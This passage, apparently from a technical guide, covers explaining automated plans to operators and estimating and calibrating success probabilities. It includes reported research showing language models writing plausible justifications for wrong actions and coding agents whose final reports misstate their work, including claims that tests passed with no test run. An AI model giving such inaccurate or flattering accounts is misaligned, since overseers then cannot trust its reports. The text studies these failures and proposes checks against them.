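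When the planner finds no plan, one may still exist. The tank is a hybrid system, because it combines discrete actions, such as shutting a valve, with continuous change, such as a rising level. Sarwar (2026) points out in *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems* that planning for such systems is undecidable in general, meaning that no program can settle every case. It is therefore accurate to tell the operator that the planner found no safe plan that opens the drain, but saying that no such plan exists requires a proof. Sarwar proposes a separate analysis of which states the system can reach, which can sometimes supply that proof.

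The comparison can also be unfair to either plan, because it uses the best plans the planner found, which may not be the best available. In Krarup and colleagues' tests, some imposed alternatives were better than the original plan, in one case about a third shorter, because the planner had missed the better plan the first time. This is useful to an operator with a hunch, but it also means that an alternative may look bad only because the planner searched it poorly.

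The new plan may also include the action the operator asked about without putting it to use. For example, a planner told to open the drain could open it for a moment and close it again. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their constraints do not guarantee that the suggested action contributes to the goal.

A second run doesn't show which plans the original search considered. If that search never reached the drain plan, it would be false to tell the operator that the system rejected the drain because of its cost, but true to say that the drain would cost more. An operator deciding whether to accept the plan mostly needs this comparison, but an accident investigator may need to know what the original search considered.

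Krarup and colleagues had 20 volunteers try the system. Half saw the differences and costs highlighted, and half saw only the two plans. Median satisfaction was 4 out of 5 with the highlighting and 3 without it. Some participants still wanted the logic behind each action, which a comparison of two plans and their costs does not provide. The study did not measure whether the comparisons helped anyone spot a bad plan.

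### Recording what a learned controller expects

A controller trained by reinforcement learning may have no explicit plan to compare. It learns by trial and error to estimate the total reward that will follow each action in each situation, called the action's value, and then takes the action with the highest value. If the tank's controller had learned this way, with the costs as negative rewards, shutting the valve would have a value of −12. A 12% chance of overflow with no stoppage would also have a value of −12, so the value alone doesn't show the possible outcomes and their probabilities, which an explanation needs.

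Yau, Russell and Hadfield (2020) prove in *What Did You Think Would Happen?* that nobody can reliably recover this information afterwards. In their example, a controller can go up or down at the first step, and both routes end in a reward of 2. The starting point has a value of 2 whichever route the controller has settled on, so nobody can infer the route from that value.

Their solution is to record the expected outcomes during training. Whenever the training program updates a value, it also updates a *belief map*, which holds the expected number of future visits to each combination of situation and action. Both updates draw on the same experience, in the same proportions. This keeps them consistent, so that the map always adds up to the value:

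Q(s, a) = Σ H(s, a; s′, a′) × R(s′, a′)

Here Q is the value of taking action *a* in situation *s*. H is the expected number of later visits to situation *s′* with action *a′*, with distant visits counting for less if the controller discounts the future. R is the reward for that visit. If overflows and stoppages each happen at most once and there is no discounting, the tank's values break down like this:

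- Shutting the valve: 0.02 × (−100) + 1 × (−10) = −12
- Opening the drain: 0.12 × (−100) + 0.3 × (−10) = −15

The system can now report that the controller expects an overflow in 2% of cases and a stoppage in all of them. Subtracting one map from the other also gives a contrast between the best action and the runner-up. Yau and colleagues did this with a simulated taxi and found a point at which two different routes were equally good, just as in their proof. (Turning learned values into a usable success probability raises further problems.)

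The belief map shows the expectations that training produced, and these may be wrong. Yau and colleagues trained one blackjack player on a small, fixed set of hands. It overestimated its chance of going bust, so it stopped drawing cards too early. The belief map revealed this error, which would not have appeared in a simulation of the real game. That is very useful to an engineer looking for the fault, but an operator could easily mistake the map for a forecast. For example, if the plant had fitted a wider inlet pipe since the training, the map would still describe the old one.

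The controller can also expect an outcome it doesn't intend, such as the production stoppage here. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a test: an agent intended an outcome if guaranteeing the same outcome under another action would make that action just as good. If opening the drain were certain to prevent an overflow, its cost would drop from 15 to 3, below the 12 for shutting the valve, so the controller intended to prevent the overflow. If opening the drain were instead certain to stop production, its cost would rise to 22, so the stoppage is a side effect. The intent explanation should be "to prevent an overflow, with a production stoppage as an expected side effect".

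The three methods would give the tank's operator noticeably different explanations:

| Method | Source of the reason | Explanation | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factor that lowered a score | The planner's existing scores | "The reserve tank is nearly full, so opening the drain risks an overflow." | Omits that the drain would probably avoid a stoppage |
| Re-planning | A second plan with the drain imposed | "Opening the drain would cut the chance of a stoppage from 100% to 30%, but raise that of an overflow from 2% to 12%." | The planner may have missed a better way to use the drain |
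| Expected outcomes | A map recorded during training | "The controller expects to prevent an overflow in 98% of cases and to stop production in all of them." | The plant may have changed since training |

The map is guaranteed to match the values only when the program stores both in tables that start at zero. Large problems need neural networks, which start from random numbers, and the map is then only approximate. Yau and colleagues warn that an approximate map could give people the wrong idea of a controller's intention and lead them to make a harmful correction. They also found that the method suits problems with a small number of situations that are easy to draw. A plant with hundreds of sensors would need a map of a few meaningful events, such as "tank overflows". They suggest this extension but did not test it.

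### Picturing the world the controller needed

A learned controller may act oddly because its surroundings have changed in a way that people have overlooked. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues, 2025) describes a method meant to make that change visible. A *world model* is a learned simulator that predicts what will follow an action. Singh and colleagues trained a second model on the same data in reverse order, so that it predicts what came before. Given the action the user wanted, this reverse model generates a picture of how the world should have looked for the controller to take that action. The user then compares the picture with the real scene.

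They tested this on 70 people, who watched an agent in a simple video game try to make coffee. In each of four scenarios, the agent failed because the experimenters had moved, blocked or removed something. Everyone saw a video and four snapshots, and 37 also saw a generated picture beside each snapshot. Participants then had to identify the cause by choosing from 16 combinations of an object and a description of what had happened to it.

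| What the experimenters changed | Correct with pictures | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed a non-essential object | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an essential object | 86% | 33% |
| Obstructed an essential object | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an essential object | 84% | 42% |
| All scenarios | 65% | 27% |

This is a large effect, and both groups took about the same time, a little over three and a half minutes per scenario. People who saw the pictures also reported a lower workload and higher satisfaction and trust. The higher trust is not entirely reassuring, because the agent had failed in every scenario they watched.

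The faults in the experiment were simpler than most real ones. The experimenters deliberately trained brittle agents that had never seen an object move, then changed one thing at a time. The comparison group had no explanation, so a plain sentence such as "the milk is not where it was" might have worked just as well. Participants also only had to name the cause. Singh and colleagues expect that such pictures would help people correct the agent's behaviour by changing its surroundings, but did not test this.

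A picture can mislead by including differences that had nothing to do with the action. The reverse model produces a plausible earlier scene, but the controller might not have acted differently in it. A designer can test this by feeding the scene back to the controller and checking whether it takes the action the user wanted.

### When a language model writes the reasons

The methods above compute something and then present it in words or pictures. A language model can instead write an explanation from a summary of the situation. Its explanations usually read better, and the operator can ask follow-up questions in plain language. But it can also write a convincing reason that played no part in the decision.

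In *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents*, Raval, Shenoy and Vaidheeswaran (2026) tested this with a software agent that tracked electricity demand in German grid data and raised or lowered generation. At each step, a language model received the agent's estimates, the forecast and the action, and had to explain the action in one sentence. Raval and colleagues selected cases where the agent had adjusted generation in the wrong direction for the next change in demand, even though its own planner rated an action in the opposite direction as better.

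In 20 such cases per model, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each fluently justified the wrong action in 16, and Gemini in 19. The figures they quoted were correct, but they wrongly presented the action as sensible, for example as a cautious way to save costs or smooth out demand. An operator who checked the figures against the screen would have found no errors.

The set-up made this outcome likely. The prompt's question about why the agent had chosen the action assumed that there was a good reason, and the prompt steered the model away from the mathematics. More importantly, the model never received the scores that the planner had used to rank its options, so any reason it gave for the choice was a guess. A more capable model might point out that the scores were missing, but it still could not report them.

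The 80–95% rate is weak evidence about language models in general. Raval and colleagues did not record exactly how they selected the cases, which came from about eight days of data, and they formalised their definition of a wrong action only after the experiment. The models tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, date from 2024. Raval and colleagues suggest asking the model whether the action was justified, or giving it the next-best action and making it compare the two, but they tested neither remedy. They also did not show the explanations to any operators, so nobody knows how many people the false reasons would have persuaded.

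A further problem is that a report on a long series of actions has to leave most of them out. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the final reports of AI coding agents with logs of what the agents had done, across 5,851 sessions with real developers. On average, a report mentioned 9.4% of the actions. A language model reconstructing the types of action from the report alone recovered roughly a fifth of the log.

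Much of this is ordinary brevity, since a report is meant to be shorter than the log. A typical session had 59 actions, and a typical report made four claims. It is more worrying that the further agents departed from their stated plans, the more their reports tended to resemble the plans instead of the actions. When agents followed their plans, their reports matched the logs fairly well. A supervisor would therefore get the least accurate reports on the sessions in which the agent improvised most.

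Some reports also included unchecked results, such as a claim that all tests had passed when the log contained no test run. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich manually checked 99 claims that simple matching rules could not settle, and found support in the logs for only 36. These claims were a sample of the harder ones, so the result does not give the error rate for reports as a whole. A language model judging the same 99 claims accepted 66, which suggests that a second language model may be a poor check on the first.

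This study looked at coding agents, which are not safety systems, and it also did not involve readers. It measured how much of the work the reports contained, but did not test whether developers relied on them too much. Experiments with people are needed to learn whether reasons of any kind change how operators rely on a system.

### Checking a reason against the planner

Two checks can catch many of these faults, whether a person or a program wrote the explanation. The first is to tie every sentence to a logged quantity. For example, if the explanation says "The reserve tank is 92% full, so opening the drain risks an overflow," the program should store references to the level reading and its time, and to the 12% chance of overflow in the planner's scores. If it cannot find a source for part of a sentence, it should drop that part or mark it as unsupported.

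"The inlet valve is shut and the level is stable" reports both an action and an outcome. A logged command to shut the valve shows only that the system tried to shut it. A position sensor can confirm that the valve closed, and later level readings can confirm that the tank stopped filling. An explanation should link each claimed outcome to the action that verified it, as Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend for coding agents.

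But correct numbers are not enough, as the grid explanations showed, so the second check is to change the cited factor in a copy of the planner and see whether the plan changes. Suppose the designer lowers the level in the reserve tank until the drain plan's chance of overflow falls from 12% to 5%. The plan's cost falls from 15 to 8, and the planner now opens the drain. This confirms that the planner had kept the drain closed because the reserve tank was nearly full. The planner switches when the chance of overflow drops below 9%, and the explanation could include that threshold.

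The designer should also change factors that the explanation leaves out. If an overflow counts for 50 points instead of 100, shutting the valve gets 11 penalty points and opening the drain gets 9, so the plan changes again. The decision depended on both the level in the reserve tank and how bad the plant's engineers consider an overflow to be. An operator might accept the tank reading but disagree with the weight given to an overflow, and can only do so if the explanation includes both.

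A few things can spoil this test:

- **Random variation.** Some planners search at random, as TenneT's does when it draws weights for its grid schedules. The designer should first run the planner several times with nothing changed, to see how often the plan changes by itself.
- **Backup reasons.** If a worker is too close to a robot and visibility is also too low, correcting either problem alone leaves the robot stopped. Both reasons are real, and the test reveals this only if the designer changes them together.
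- **Impossible situations.** Some quantities move together, such as the level in a tank and the pressure at its base. Changing one without the other asks the planner about a plant that could not exist, and its answer may mean little.

An explanation can pass both checks and still accompany a bad plan. If the reserve tank's gauge has stuck at 92% while the tank is nearly empty, the log will contain that reading, and the plan will change when the designer alters the reading. The stated reason matches how the plan was chosen, but the operator should still open the drain. Only a second gauge, or someone who looks at the tank, would reveal the mistake.

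## Computing a success probability and checking it against outcomes

An engineer can check a stated reason by inspecting the planner. A success probability is a forecast, so engineers can test it only against a record of plans and their outcomes. To keep that record, they first have to decide what counts as success.

### What the number is a probability of

In NASA's studies, success meant landing on the first attempt, so the 34% chance of success in one of Ho and colleagues' messages did not imply a 66% chance of crashing.

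A plan's probability of success depends on how success is defined. If each landing attempt had an independent 34% chance of success, a pilot with fuel for three attempts would land in about 71% of cases. The real figure would probably be lower, since a crosswind that spoils the first approach is likely to spoil the second. *Trajectory Planning for Mission Survivability of Autonomous Vehicles* uses a broader definition, in which the vehicle succeeds if it completes its primary mission or, failing that, lands safely at an alternative site. Under that definition, a missed approach followed by a safe landing at another airport would count as a success.

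The probability of success also depends on the time limit. A tank may be very unlikely to overflow in the next ten minutes but much more likely to do so overnight. The starting time can matter just as much. In one run of NASA's 2010 simulator trial, the planner would have recommended a right turn if the crew had decided immediately after the damage occurred. By the time they decided, the aircraft could no longer practically make that turn. Meuleau and colleagues report that crews needed four to five minutes for the hardest decisions even with the planner's help, and an aircraft flying at 300 knots covers 20 to 25 nautical miles in that time. A usable definition of success therefore includes the outcome, the number of attempts, the time limit and when the plan has to start.

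### How NASA's planner scored a runway

The planner's original risk model dates from 2009. Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues, in *An Emergency Landing Planner for Damaged Aircraft*, started with the chance of keeping control for one nautical mile and raised it to the length of the flight leg:

P(leg) = (P(stable) × P(weather)^S × P(no further damage))^D

P(stable) describes how well the crew can control the aircraft, and D is the distance in nautical miles. P(weather), set at 0.9, is the chance that an undamaged aircraft gets through a mile of light weather. S is the severity of the weather, from 1 for light to 5 for extreme, and the weather term drops out in clear air. The last term, set at 0.99 per mile, accounts for the risk that the aircraft's condition gets worse on the way. Each turn multiplies the result by a further factor.

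The approach adds factors for cloud and visibility. The ceiling factor is 1 if the cloud base is at least 1,000 feet above the decision altitude, where a pilot who cannot see the runway must break off the approach. The factor falls linearly to 0 as the cloud base drops to the decision altitude. The visibility factor falls linearly from 1 at three miles to 0 at half a mile.

The model calculates the runway length needed as 40 feet for each knot of approach speed, after subtracting the headwind. Water, snow or ice can double that length. A runway that is too short gets a factor equal to its length divided by the length needed, and further factors cover width, speed and crosswind.

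Suppose an aircraft that handles well flies 40 miles in clear air to a runway with low cloud. Its approach speed minus the headwind is 130 knots, so it needs 5,200 feet of runway. In this example, the factors for turns, runway width, speed and crosswind are all 1.

| Factor | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 40 miles at 0.99 per mile | 0.99^40 | 0.67 |
| 800-foot ceiling, 200-foot decision altitude | (800 − 200) / 1,000 | 0.60 |
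| Visibility of 2.5 miles | (2.5 − 0.5) / 2.5 | 0.80 |
| 5,000-foot runway where the aircraft needs 5,200 | 5,000 / 5,200 | 0.96 |
| All factors multiplied | 0.67 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.96 | 0.31 |

Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues kept the phases of flight separate instead of doing this last multiplication. They converted each phase into an expected number of deaths, roughly the chance of failure times the number of people on board. For the approach, they also counted the people living in a tenth of a square mile below. For an airport with no emergency services, they squared the runway factor, which in this example almost doubles the expected deaths from the landing. They described the result as a rough way to rank the options and did not intend to show pilots the numbers.

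The example supports that decision. Meuleau, Plaunt and colleagues assumed the figure of 0.99 per mile and describe its effect as a mild bias towards shorter routes. Taken literally, it means that an aircraft that is handling well would be lost on about one in three 40-mile flights. With 150 people on board, that is about 50 expected deaths before the approach begins. The model also gives an undamaged airliner only a 59% chance of getting through each mile of an extreme thunderstorm. The researchers acknowledged that this might be too low, but kept it for the time being because it steered the search away from storms.

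Small changes to the assumption make a large difference. At 0.995 per mile, the 31% in the example becomes 38%, and at 0.98 it becomes 21%. The ranking is more stable because the same assumption applies to every runway, but it can also change. Suppose another runway has perfect weather and ample length but is 80 miles away. At 0.99 per mile it ranks above the nearer runway, 45% to 31%, but at 0.98 it ranks just below it, 20% to 21%.

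Multiplying all the probabilities together also combines failures of very different severity. Of the 69% chance of failure in the example, about 33 points come from losing control of the aircraft on the way, 35 from low cloud or poor visibility on the approach, and one from the short runway. The 2009 model treats all of these as fatal to everyone on board. In the percentage later shown to pilots, a missed approach counted as a go-around. A pilot who read "31%" in that later sense would not know that nearly half of the failures were losses of control, so a display needs at least one more number, for the chance of an accident.

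Multiplying the probabilities is also correct only if the hazards are independent. Low cloud and poor visibility both keep the pilot from seeing the runway, so many of the same approaches might fail for both reasons. If the two overlapped completely, they would reduce the chance of success to 0.60 instead of 0.48, and the final figure would be 39%. The later version, which allowed for interactions between risks, may have reduced this error.

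### Was the model ever calibrated?

Slides from NASA Ames Research Center (2011) show that the per-mile formula was still in use two years later. By 2014, Ho and colleagues were showing pilots a percentage. Between 2009 and 2014, the closest thing to a check against outcomes was the 2010 simulator trial, where crews crashed at Colorado Springs but generally landed safely on the runway the planner ranked first. Meuleau and colleagues conclude that this lends "some credence" to their risk model.

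It certainly fits the formulas. One mile of visibility, as at Colorado Springs, gives a factor of only 0.2, and the 13,000-foot runway scores no higher than one that is just long enough. But the crashes support the planner's ranking of two runways, and a planner can rank runways correctly even when its probabilities are all far too high or too low.

The trial was also too small to test the percentages. Five crews flew 16 runs each, so there were at most 80 landings. Some runs ended once the crew had made a decision, and the rest covered different kinds of damage, weather and pilot aid.

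It did reveal several gaps in the model. Meuleau and colleagues decided the model should give more weight to crosswinds and gusts when the rudder is damaged, and to touchdown speed, because tyres can burst. The model also left out rough terrain near the approach path, which the pilots did consider. With hindsight, the researchers would first have had pilots fly approaches to many airports with different damage and weather, and used the results to improve the model before testing anyone's decisions. Those flights would have supplied the outcomes needed for calibration.

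Later planners rank plans without computing a probability. Brandt and colleagues tested a version with adjustable weights, which combined its ratings for risk, fuel, distance and facilities into an overall score. Giving more weight to hospitals can move Cheyenne up the list, but it doesn't change the chance of landing there successfully. The score therefore measures how well an airport suits the operator's priorities.

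In *Airspace-aware Contingency Landing Planning*, Tekaslan and Atkins (2026) also use a weighted score to choose a runway for an aircraft without engine power. The aircraft's spare height gets the largest weight. They measure a route's danger to other traffic as the number of seconds spent in or near busy air corridors, with more dangerous places counting for more. Scores like these are good enough for choosing between plans, but a designer shouldn't present them as percentage chances of success.

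### Estimating success from a robot's own attempts

A controller that learned by trial and error may have no list of hazards whose probabilities can be multiplied, but its past attempts can be used to estimate its chance of success. In *Explainable robotic systems*, Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues (2020) tried three ways of doing this with a simulated robot that had to cross a floor of six rooms to reach a table. Two routes of equal length led to the table, and each of the four rooms along the way had an exit from which the robot could not return. The robot received a reward of 1 for reaching the table and −1 for taking an exit. The researchers trained 20 robots for 300 attempts each and averaged the results.

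The simplest estimate comes from counting. For each action in each room, the program divides the number of times the robot took the action in a successful attempt by the total number of times it took the action. After 50 attempts, the estimated chance of success from the first room was 70% for moving right and 48% for moving left. Neither route was better, so the difference reflected which one the robots had learned first. After 300 attempts, both estimates were close to 90%.

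Every move in this version of the task worked as intended, so a robot that knew the way could have succeeded every time. The counts were lower because they included the robots' early mistakes and their exploration during training, when they kept trying actions that looked worse in case they turned out better. A robot that failed 30 of its first 50 attempts and none of the next 250 would also finish with a 90% success rate. An operator deciding whether to let a trained robot proceed needs its current success rate with exploration switched off.

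The program also has to store every attempt, which becomes impractical for large tasks. Cruz and colleagues' second method keeps a single number for each action in each situation and adjusts it after every step:

P(s, a) ← P(s, a) + α × [φ + P(s′, a′) − P(s, a)]

P(s, a) is the estimated chance of success after action *a* in situation *s*, and P(s′, a′) is the estimate for the next situation and action. The success flag φ is 1 if the step completes the task and 0 otherwise. The learning rate α, set at 0.3, determines how far each new experience moves the estimate.

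Early failures fade from these estimates, but a high learning rate also makes the estimates change sharply after a single outcome. If an action with an estimate of 90% leads directly to failure once, its estimate drops to 63%. An operator might think the plan has become much less likely to succeed, when the drop mostly reflects the learning rate. The table also describes the robot's behavior during training, including its exploration.

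Their third method needs no extra memory, because it calculates the probability from the values that the controller already uses to choose its actions. A controller of this kind usually discounts later rewards. With a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 that is *n* steps away is worth 0.9^n. Cruz and colleagues work backwards from an action's value, Q, to the number of steps, and then convert the steps into a percentage. The combined formula is:

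P ≈ (1 − σ) × (½ × log₁₀(Q / R) + 1)

R is the reward for completing the task, and σ is the chance that a move goes somewhere unintended. Results below 0 become 0, and results above 1 become 1.

This formula measures distance more than risk, as a few simple cases show. They all use a discount of 0.9, a reward of 1 and a σ of 0.

| Situation | True chance of success | Formula's result |
|---|---|---|
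| Certain to succeed, reward 10 steps away | 100% | 77% |
| Certain to succeed, reward 44 steps away | 100% | 0% |
| Succeeds or fails at once, failure costs nothing | 50% | 85% |
| Succeeds or fails at once, failure costs 1 | 50% | 0% |

With a discount of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the result in the first row would rise from 77% to 98%, although the robot would be no more likely to succeed. The bottom two rows differ only in the penalty for failure, which is also a training setting. The formula cannot recover the true probability of success because a single value combines how large the rewards are, how far away they are and how likely they are, much as the tank controller's value of −12 could result from more than one mix of outcomes. Setting σ above 0 reduces the result by a fixed proportion but doesn't separate these three factors.

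Cruz and colleagues nevertheless found that the formula came closer to the counts than the learned table did. The formula's typical error was 7 to 10 percentage points, compared with 10 to 13 for the table. When they made one move in ten unreliable, the table's error for moving right was slightly larger than the error of a copy of the counts to which they had added noise.

The counts are a poor standard of accuracy, however, because they include failures during training and so understate what a trained robot can do. The test was also easy for the formula, which subtracts about 2.3 points for each step. The table was only a few steps from the start, so the formula's result happened to fall near the 90% from the counts, which was due to the training failures.

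They then used the formula for a simulated robotic arm that sorted six objects using camera images. The formula gave the first action, grabbing an object, a 59% chance of leading to success. They did not compare this with how often the trained arm finished the task, so the accuracy of the 59% figure is unknown. In a small demonstration with a physical robot, they reported a probability of 95.8% for an action with a value of 0.744, but the formula as printed gives 93.6%. The difference is small, but it shows why the code that produces the displayed number should be tested as well as the equation.

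### Simulating many possible futures

A more direct approach, the Monte Carlo method, is to fix the plan, run it many times in a simulator and count how often it succeeds. For the chemical tank, the program might start each run with a slightly different inflow, reserve-tank level and valve speed, drawn from the ranges the engineers consider plausible. If the main tank overflows in 120 of 1,000 runs with the drain open, the estimated chance of an overflow is 12%.

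The program should test every plan on the same 1,000 futures so that no plan looks better only because it got milder inflows. It should also save the individual results, since they can show the operator the conditions in which a plan fails. If most of the 120 overflows occurred when the reserve tank started above 90%, checking that tank's level is the best thing the operator can do before deciding.

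With 1,000 runs, chance alone could shift the 12% by about two percentage points either way. More runs reduce this sampling error but don't correct mistakes in the simulator. If the simulator still contains an inlet pipe that the plant has replaced, a million runs will give a very precise probability for the plant as it was before the replacement. Displaying "12.04%" because the program completed a million runs implies far more accuracy than the model can support.

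The simulation also has to account for differences between crews. In the 2010 trial, pilots who had flown fast military aircraft did much better at the high-speed landings that two of the three kinds of damage required, so the chance of success on the same runway depended on the crew. A simulation with one ideal pilot would leave out this variation and the minutes that a real crew spends deciding.

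Estimating an automated system's chance of success may take repeated runs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistent AI agents are by running each task several times under identical conditions and recording the share of successes. If a plan relies on such an agent, one successful rehearsal is weak evidence that the plan will work.

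Tekaslan and Atkins' planner gives an idea of how long such an estimate would take. On a laptop, it finds a route for a Cessna 182 without engine power in an average of 2.9 seconds when it considers only the danger to other traffic. The planner assumes a steady wind known in advance. A designer could estimate the route's probability of success by simulating the flight in 1,000 different winds, which a computer could do quickly if the route stayed fixed.

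A real pilot would respond to the wind, though, and might need a new route. If each of the 1,000 futures included one new 2.9-second search, running the searches one after another would take 48 minutes. The designer would have to spread them over many processors, calculate common cases in advance, or accept a less realistic estimate. Tekaslan and Atkins made a similar compromise in the planner, choosing a version that finds a good route in time because the one that guaranteed the best route took minutes.

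### Comparing stated probabilities with what happened

Whichever method produces the number, the test of probability calibration is the same. The evaluator groups plans by their stated probability and works out what share of each group succeeded. Here is an invented record of 200 plans:

| Stated probability | Plans | Succeeded | Observed share | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | 88 | 88% | 2 points |
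| 60% | 60 | 42 | 70% | 10 points |
| 30% | 40 | 8 | 20% | 10 points |

A *reliability diagram* plots the stated probabilities along the bottom and the observed shares up the side. Perfectly calibrated groups lie on the diagonal. The system is too optimistic where points fall below the diagonal and too pessimistic where they lie above it. Here, the 30% group is below the diagonal and the 60% group is above it.

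Rabanser and colleagues average the gaps, giving larger groups more weight, then subtract the result from 1 so that a higher score is better. The average gap in this record is 6 points. This average ignores the direction of each gap, which matters to an operator. Plans in the 60% group work more often than stated, so an operator may reject some that were worth trying. Plans in the 30% group, already the riskiest, fail more often than stated.

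Even a perfectly calibrated system may not help an operator choose between plans. In this record, 138 of the 200 plans (69%) succeeded, so a system that displayed "69%" for every plan would have an average gap of zero. The probabilities also need *discrimination*, meaning that plans that succeed should generally get higher probabilities than plans that fail. Rabanser and colleagues measure this by pairing every success with every failure and counting how often the success had the higher probability.

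The *Brier score* reflects both qualities. For each plan, the evaluator squares the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure. A plan given 90% scores 0.01 if it succeeds and 0.81 if it fails. The Brier score is the average over all plans, and lower is better, although Rabanser and colleagues again subtract it from 1. The 200 plans score 0.153. Displaying "69%" every time would score 0.214, so the varied probabilities do better despite their gaps. A system also can't improve its expected score by stating a probability other than its best estimate.

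The Brier score is much less useful for rare disasters. Suppose a plan succeeds 99% of the time. A system that correctly reports 99% gets an expected score of 0.0099, and one that reports 100% gets 0.0100. The difference is tiny, yet an operator who reads "100%" has no reason to prepare for a failure. For very safe plans, an evaluator should therefore check what probability the system had assigned to each failure that occurred.

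### Why interventions leave so little evidence

Rabanser and colleagues could test 15 AI models on two collections of tasks because every task ended in a recorded result and could be run again. But a protective system may act only a few times a year, and every emergency is different.

Small numbers leave a wide range of possibilities. If 45 of 50 interventions succeed, the observed rate is 90%, but the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. The system might fail one time in five or one time in 25. Supporting a claim about very high reliability takes far more cases:

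| Record | Success rate it supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 interventions, no failures | At least 94% |
| 300 interventions, no failures | At least 99% |
| 475 interventions, one failure | At least 99% |
| 3,000 interventions, no failures | At least 99.9% |

The figure of 300 follows from the same reasoning as for the Auto-GCAS test record. A system that succeeds exactly 99% of the time has about a 5% chance (0.99^300) of completing 300 interventions without a failure. A plant with ten interventions a year would need 30 years to collect that many, and would probably replace the software several times during that period. After each change that could affect the estimates, part of the old record would no longer apply.

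Checking calibration takes even more data, because each group of probabilities needs its own sample. To find out whether plans given an 80% chance of success succeed between 75% and 85% of the time, an evaluator needs about 250 of them. Five such groups would take more than 1,000 plans. These calculations assume that the cases are independent. One error in the weather data could spoil all ten diversions around the same thunderstorm, so they provide less evidence than ten diversions on different days.

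Operators' choices can bias the record of outcomes, because nobody finds out whether a rejected plan would have worked. Suppose a planner gives 100 plans a 60% chance each, and exactly 60 of them would succeed. The operators notice problems that the planner missed and reject 40 plans, of which only 10 would have worked. Of the 60 plans they accept, 50 succeed, or 83%. The planner looks too pessimistic, although its 60% estimate matched the success rate across all 100 plans. If an engineer raised the estimate to 83%, operators would see a number that was too high for the plans they ought to question.

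An operator may also accept a plan and then change it. In one of the 2010 runs, the pilots turned more tightly than the planner suggested and joined the final approach further from the airport. The result of that flight is only indirect evidence about the route the planner had scored. A log for calibration should therefore record the plan as the operator saw it, its probability when the operator decided, any changes to the plan, and what happened. It should also record the alternatives the operator rejected and the software version.

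It is hard to tell whether a protective action prevented an accident. If the system shuts the inlet valve and the tank stays below its limit, the plan succeeded by its own definition, but the level might have stopped rising anyway. Suppose that 98% of alarms end without an overflow when the valve is shut, and that 90% would end without one if nobody acted. The success probability is 98%, but shutting the valve prevents an overflow in only 8% of alarms, and it stops production every time. An operator deciding whether to accept the action needs both the 98% and the 8%, but if the system always acts, the plant's own records can supply only the 98%.

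A simulator can help with all of these problems. Crews can fly approaches they would normally refuse, as Meuleau and colleagues wished they had arranged, and engineers can rerun an emergency without the intervention to see whether an accident follows. The results depend on how realistic the simulator is, so it needs checking against real events where possible. In normal operation, a system could sometimes choose at random between two plans it rates as almost equally good and equally safe. That would produce outcomes for plans it would otherwise never recommend, though few operators would accept this in a serious emergency.

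Engineers can also test parts of a success probability separately, since far more data exists for some parts than for the whole. Airliners land in low cloud every day, so engineers could use flight records to measure how often crews land on the first attempt with an 800-foot ceiling or 2.5 miles of visibility, and replace the straight lines in the 2009 model with those rates. The records would help very little with the chance that a damaged aircraft stays under control for another mile, which engineers would still have to estimate from simulators and a few real accidents. In the worked example, that factor cuts the chance of success by a third before the approach begins.

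## Showing a success probability so that it is read correctly

A plan with a 60% chance of success sounds like a gamble, and one with a 95% chance sounds safe. Yet an operator can be right to accept the 60% plan and veto the 95% one, depending on what would happen otherwise:

| | 60% plan | 95% plan |
|---|---|---|
| Good outcome with the plan | 60% | 95% |
| Good outcome if nobody acts | 10% | 97% |
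| Gain from acting | 50 points | −2 points |

The 60% plan fails in four cases out of ten, but without it nine out of ten end badly. The 95% plan makes things slightly worse, because nearly all of these situations would have resolved without it, and the action carries its own risks. An operator shown only "60%" or "95%" could easily make the wrong decision in both cases.

### Comparing the plan with doing nothing

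Most interventions cost something even when they work, such as fuel, delay or lost production. Let P₁ be the chance of a good outcome with the plan and P₀ the chance without any action. L is the loss that a bad outcome would cause, and C is the cost of acting. Doing nothing has an expected cost of (1 − P₀) × L, and the plan has one of (1 − P₁) × L + C. The plan is the cheaper of the two when:

(P₁ − P₀) × L > C

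The operator should accept a plan when the gain in probability times the loss avoided exceeds the loss caused by acting. If a bad outcome counts as a loss of 100 points and acting causes a loss of 10, the 60% plan is well worth accepting because it gains 50 points. The 95% plan loses 2 points even if acting causes no other loss, so the operator should veto it.

The same success probability can justify an action on one day and not on another, because it also matters how likely success is without the action. Suppose shutting a tank's inlet valve gives a 98% chance of avoiding an overflow, but the resulting production stoppage is worthwhile only if it raises that chance by more than 10 percentage points. If the chance is already 90% with the valve open, shutting it adds only 8 points, which doesn't justify the stoppage. If the level is rising so fast that the chance is only 30%, shutting the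 valve adds 68 points, which easily justifies it.

The operator also needs to see the next-best plan. If the alternative to the 60% plan has a 55% chance of success but a penalty of 2 points instead of 10, it is the better choice, with a net gain of 43 points against 40. In an aircraft diversion, only the comparison between alternatives matters, because an aircraft whose destination has closed has to land somewhere. Ho and colleagues put each airport's percentage on that airport's own page, so pilots had to remember one figure while they looked up the next.

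The phrase "if nobody acts" needs a time limit, because it could mean that nobody ever acts or that nobody acts for the next five minutes. If the operator can still shut the valve five minutes from now, waiting for another level reading may be better than either shutting it now or leaving it open permanently.

The rule also assumes that all bad outcomes are about equally bad. If a go-around and a crash are both possible, the calculation has to multiply the probability of each by its own loss.

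Errors in the estimates matter most when the gain is small. If P₁ and P₀ could each be wrong by three points, the difference between them could be wrong by six. That hardly affects a gain of 50 points, but it could erase most of a gain of eight. If the plant's system always acts, P₀ is the less reliable estimate.

### Numbers, words and colours

The same estimate can reach the operator in several forms:

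| Format | Example | Advantage | Likely misreading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "60%" | Easy to compare with the chance without action | More exact than the estimate really is |
| Frequency | "6 in 10 such landings succeed on the first attempt" | Makes clear what kind of case it counts | A record of real landings, when it may come from a simulator |
| Words | "Likely to succeed" | Quick to read or hear | Depends on what each person means by "likely" |
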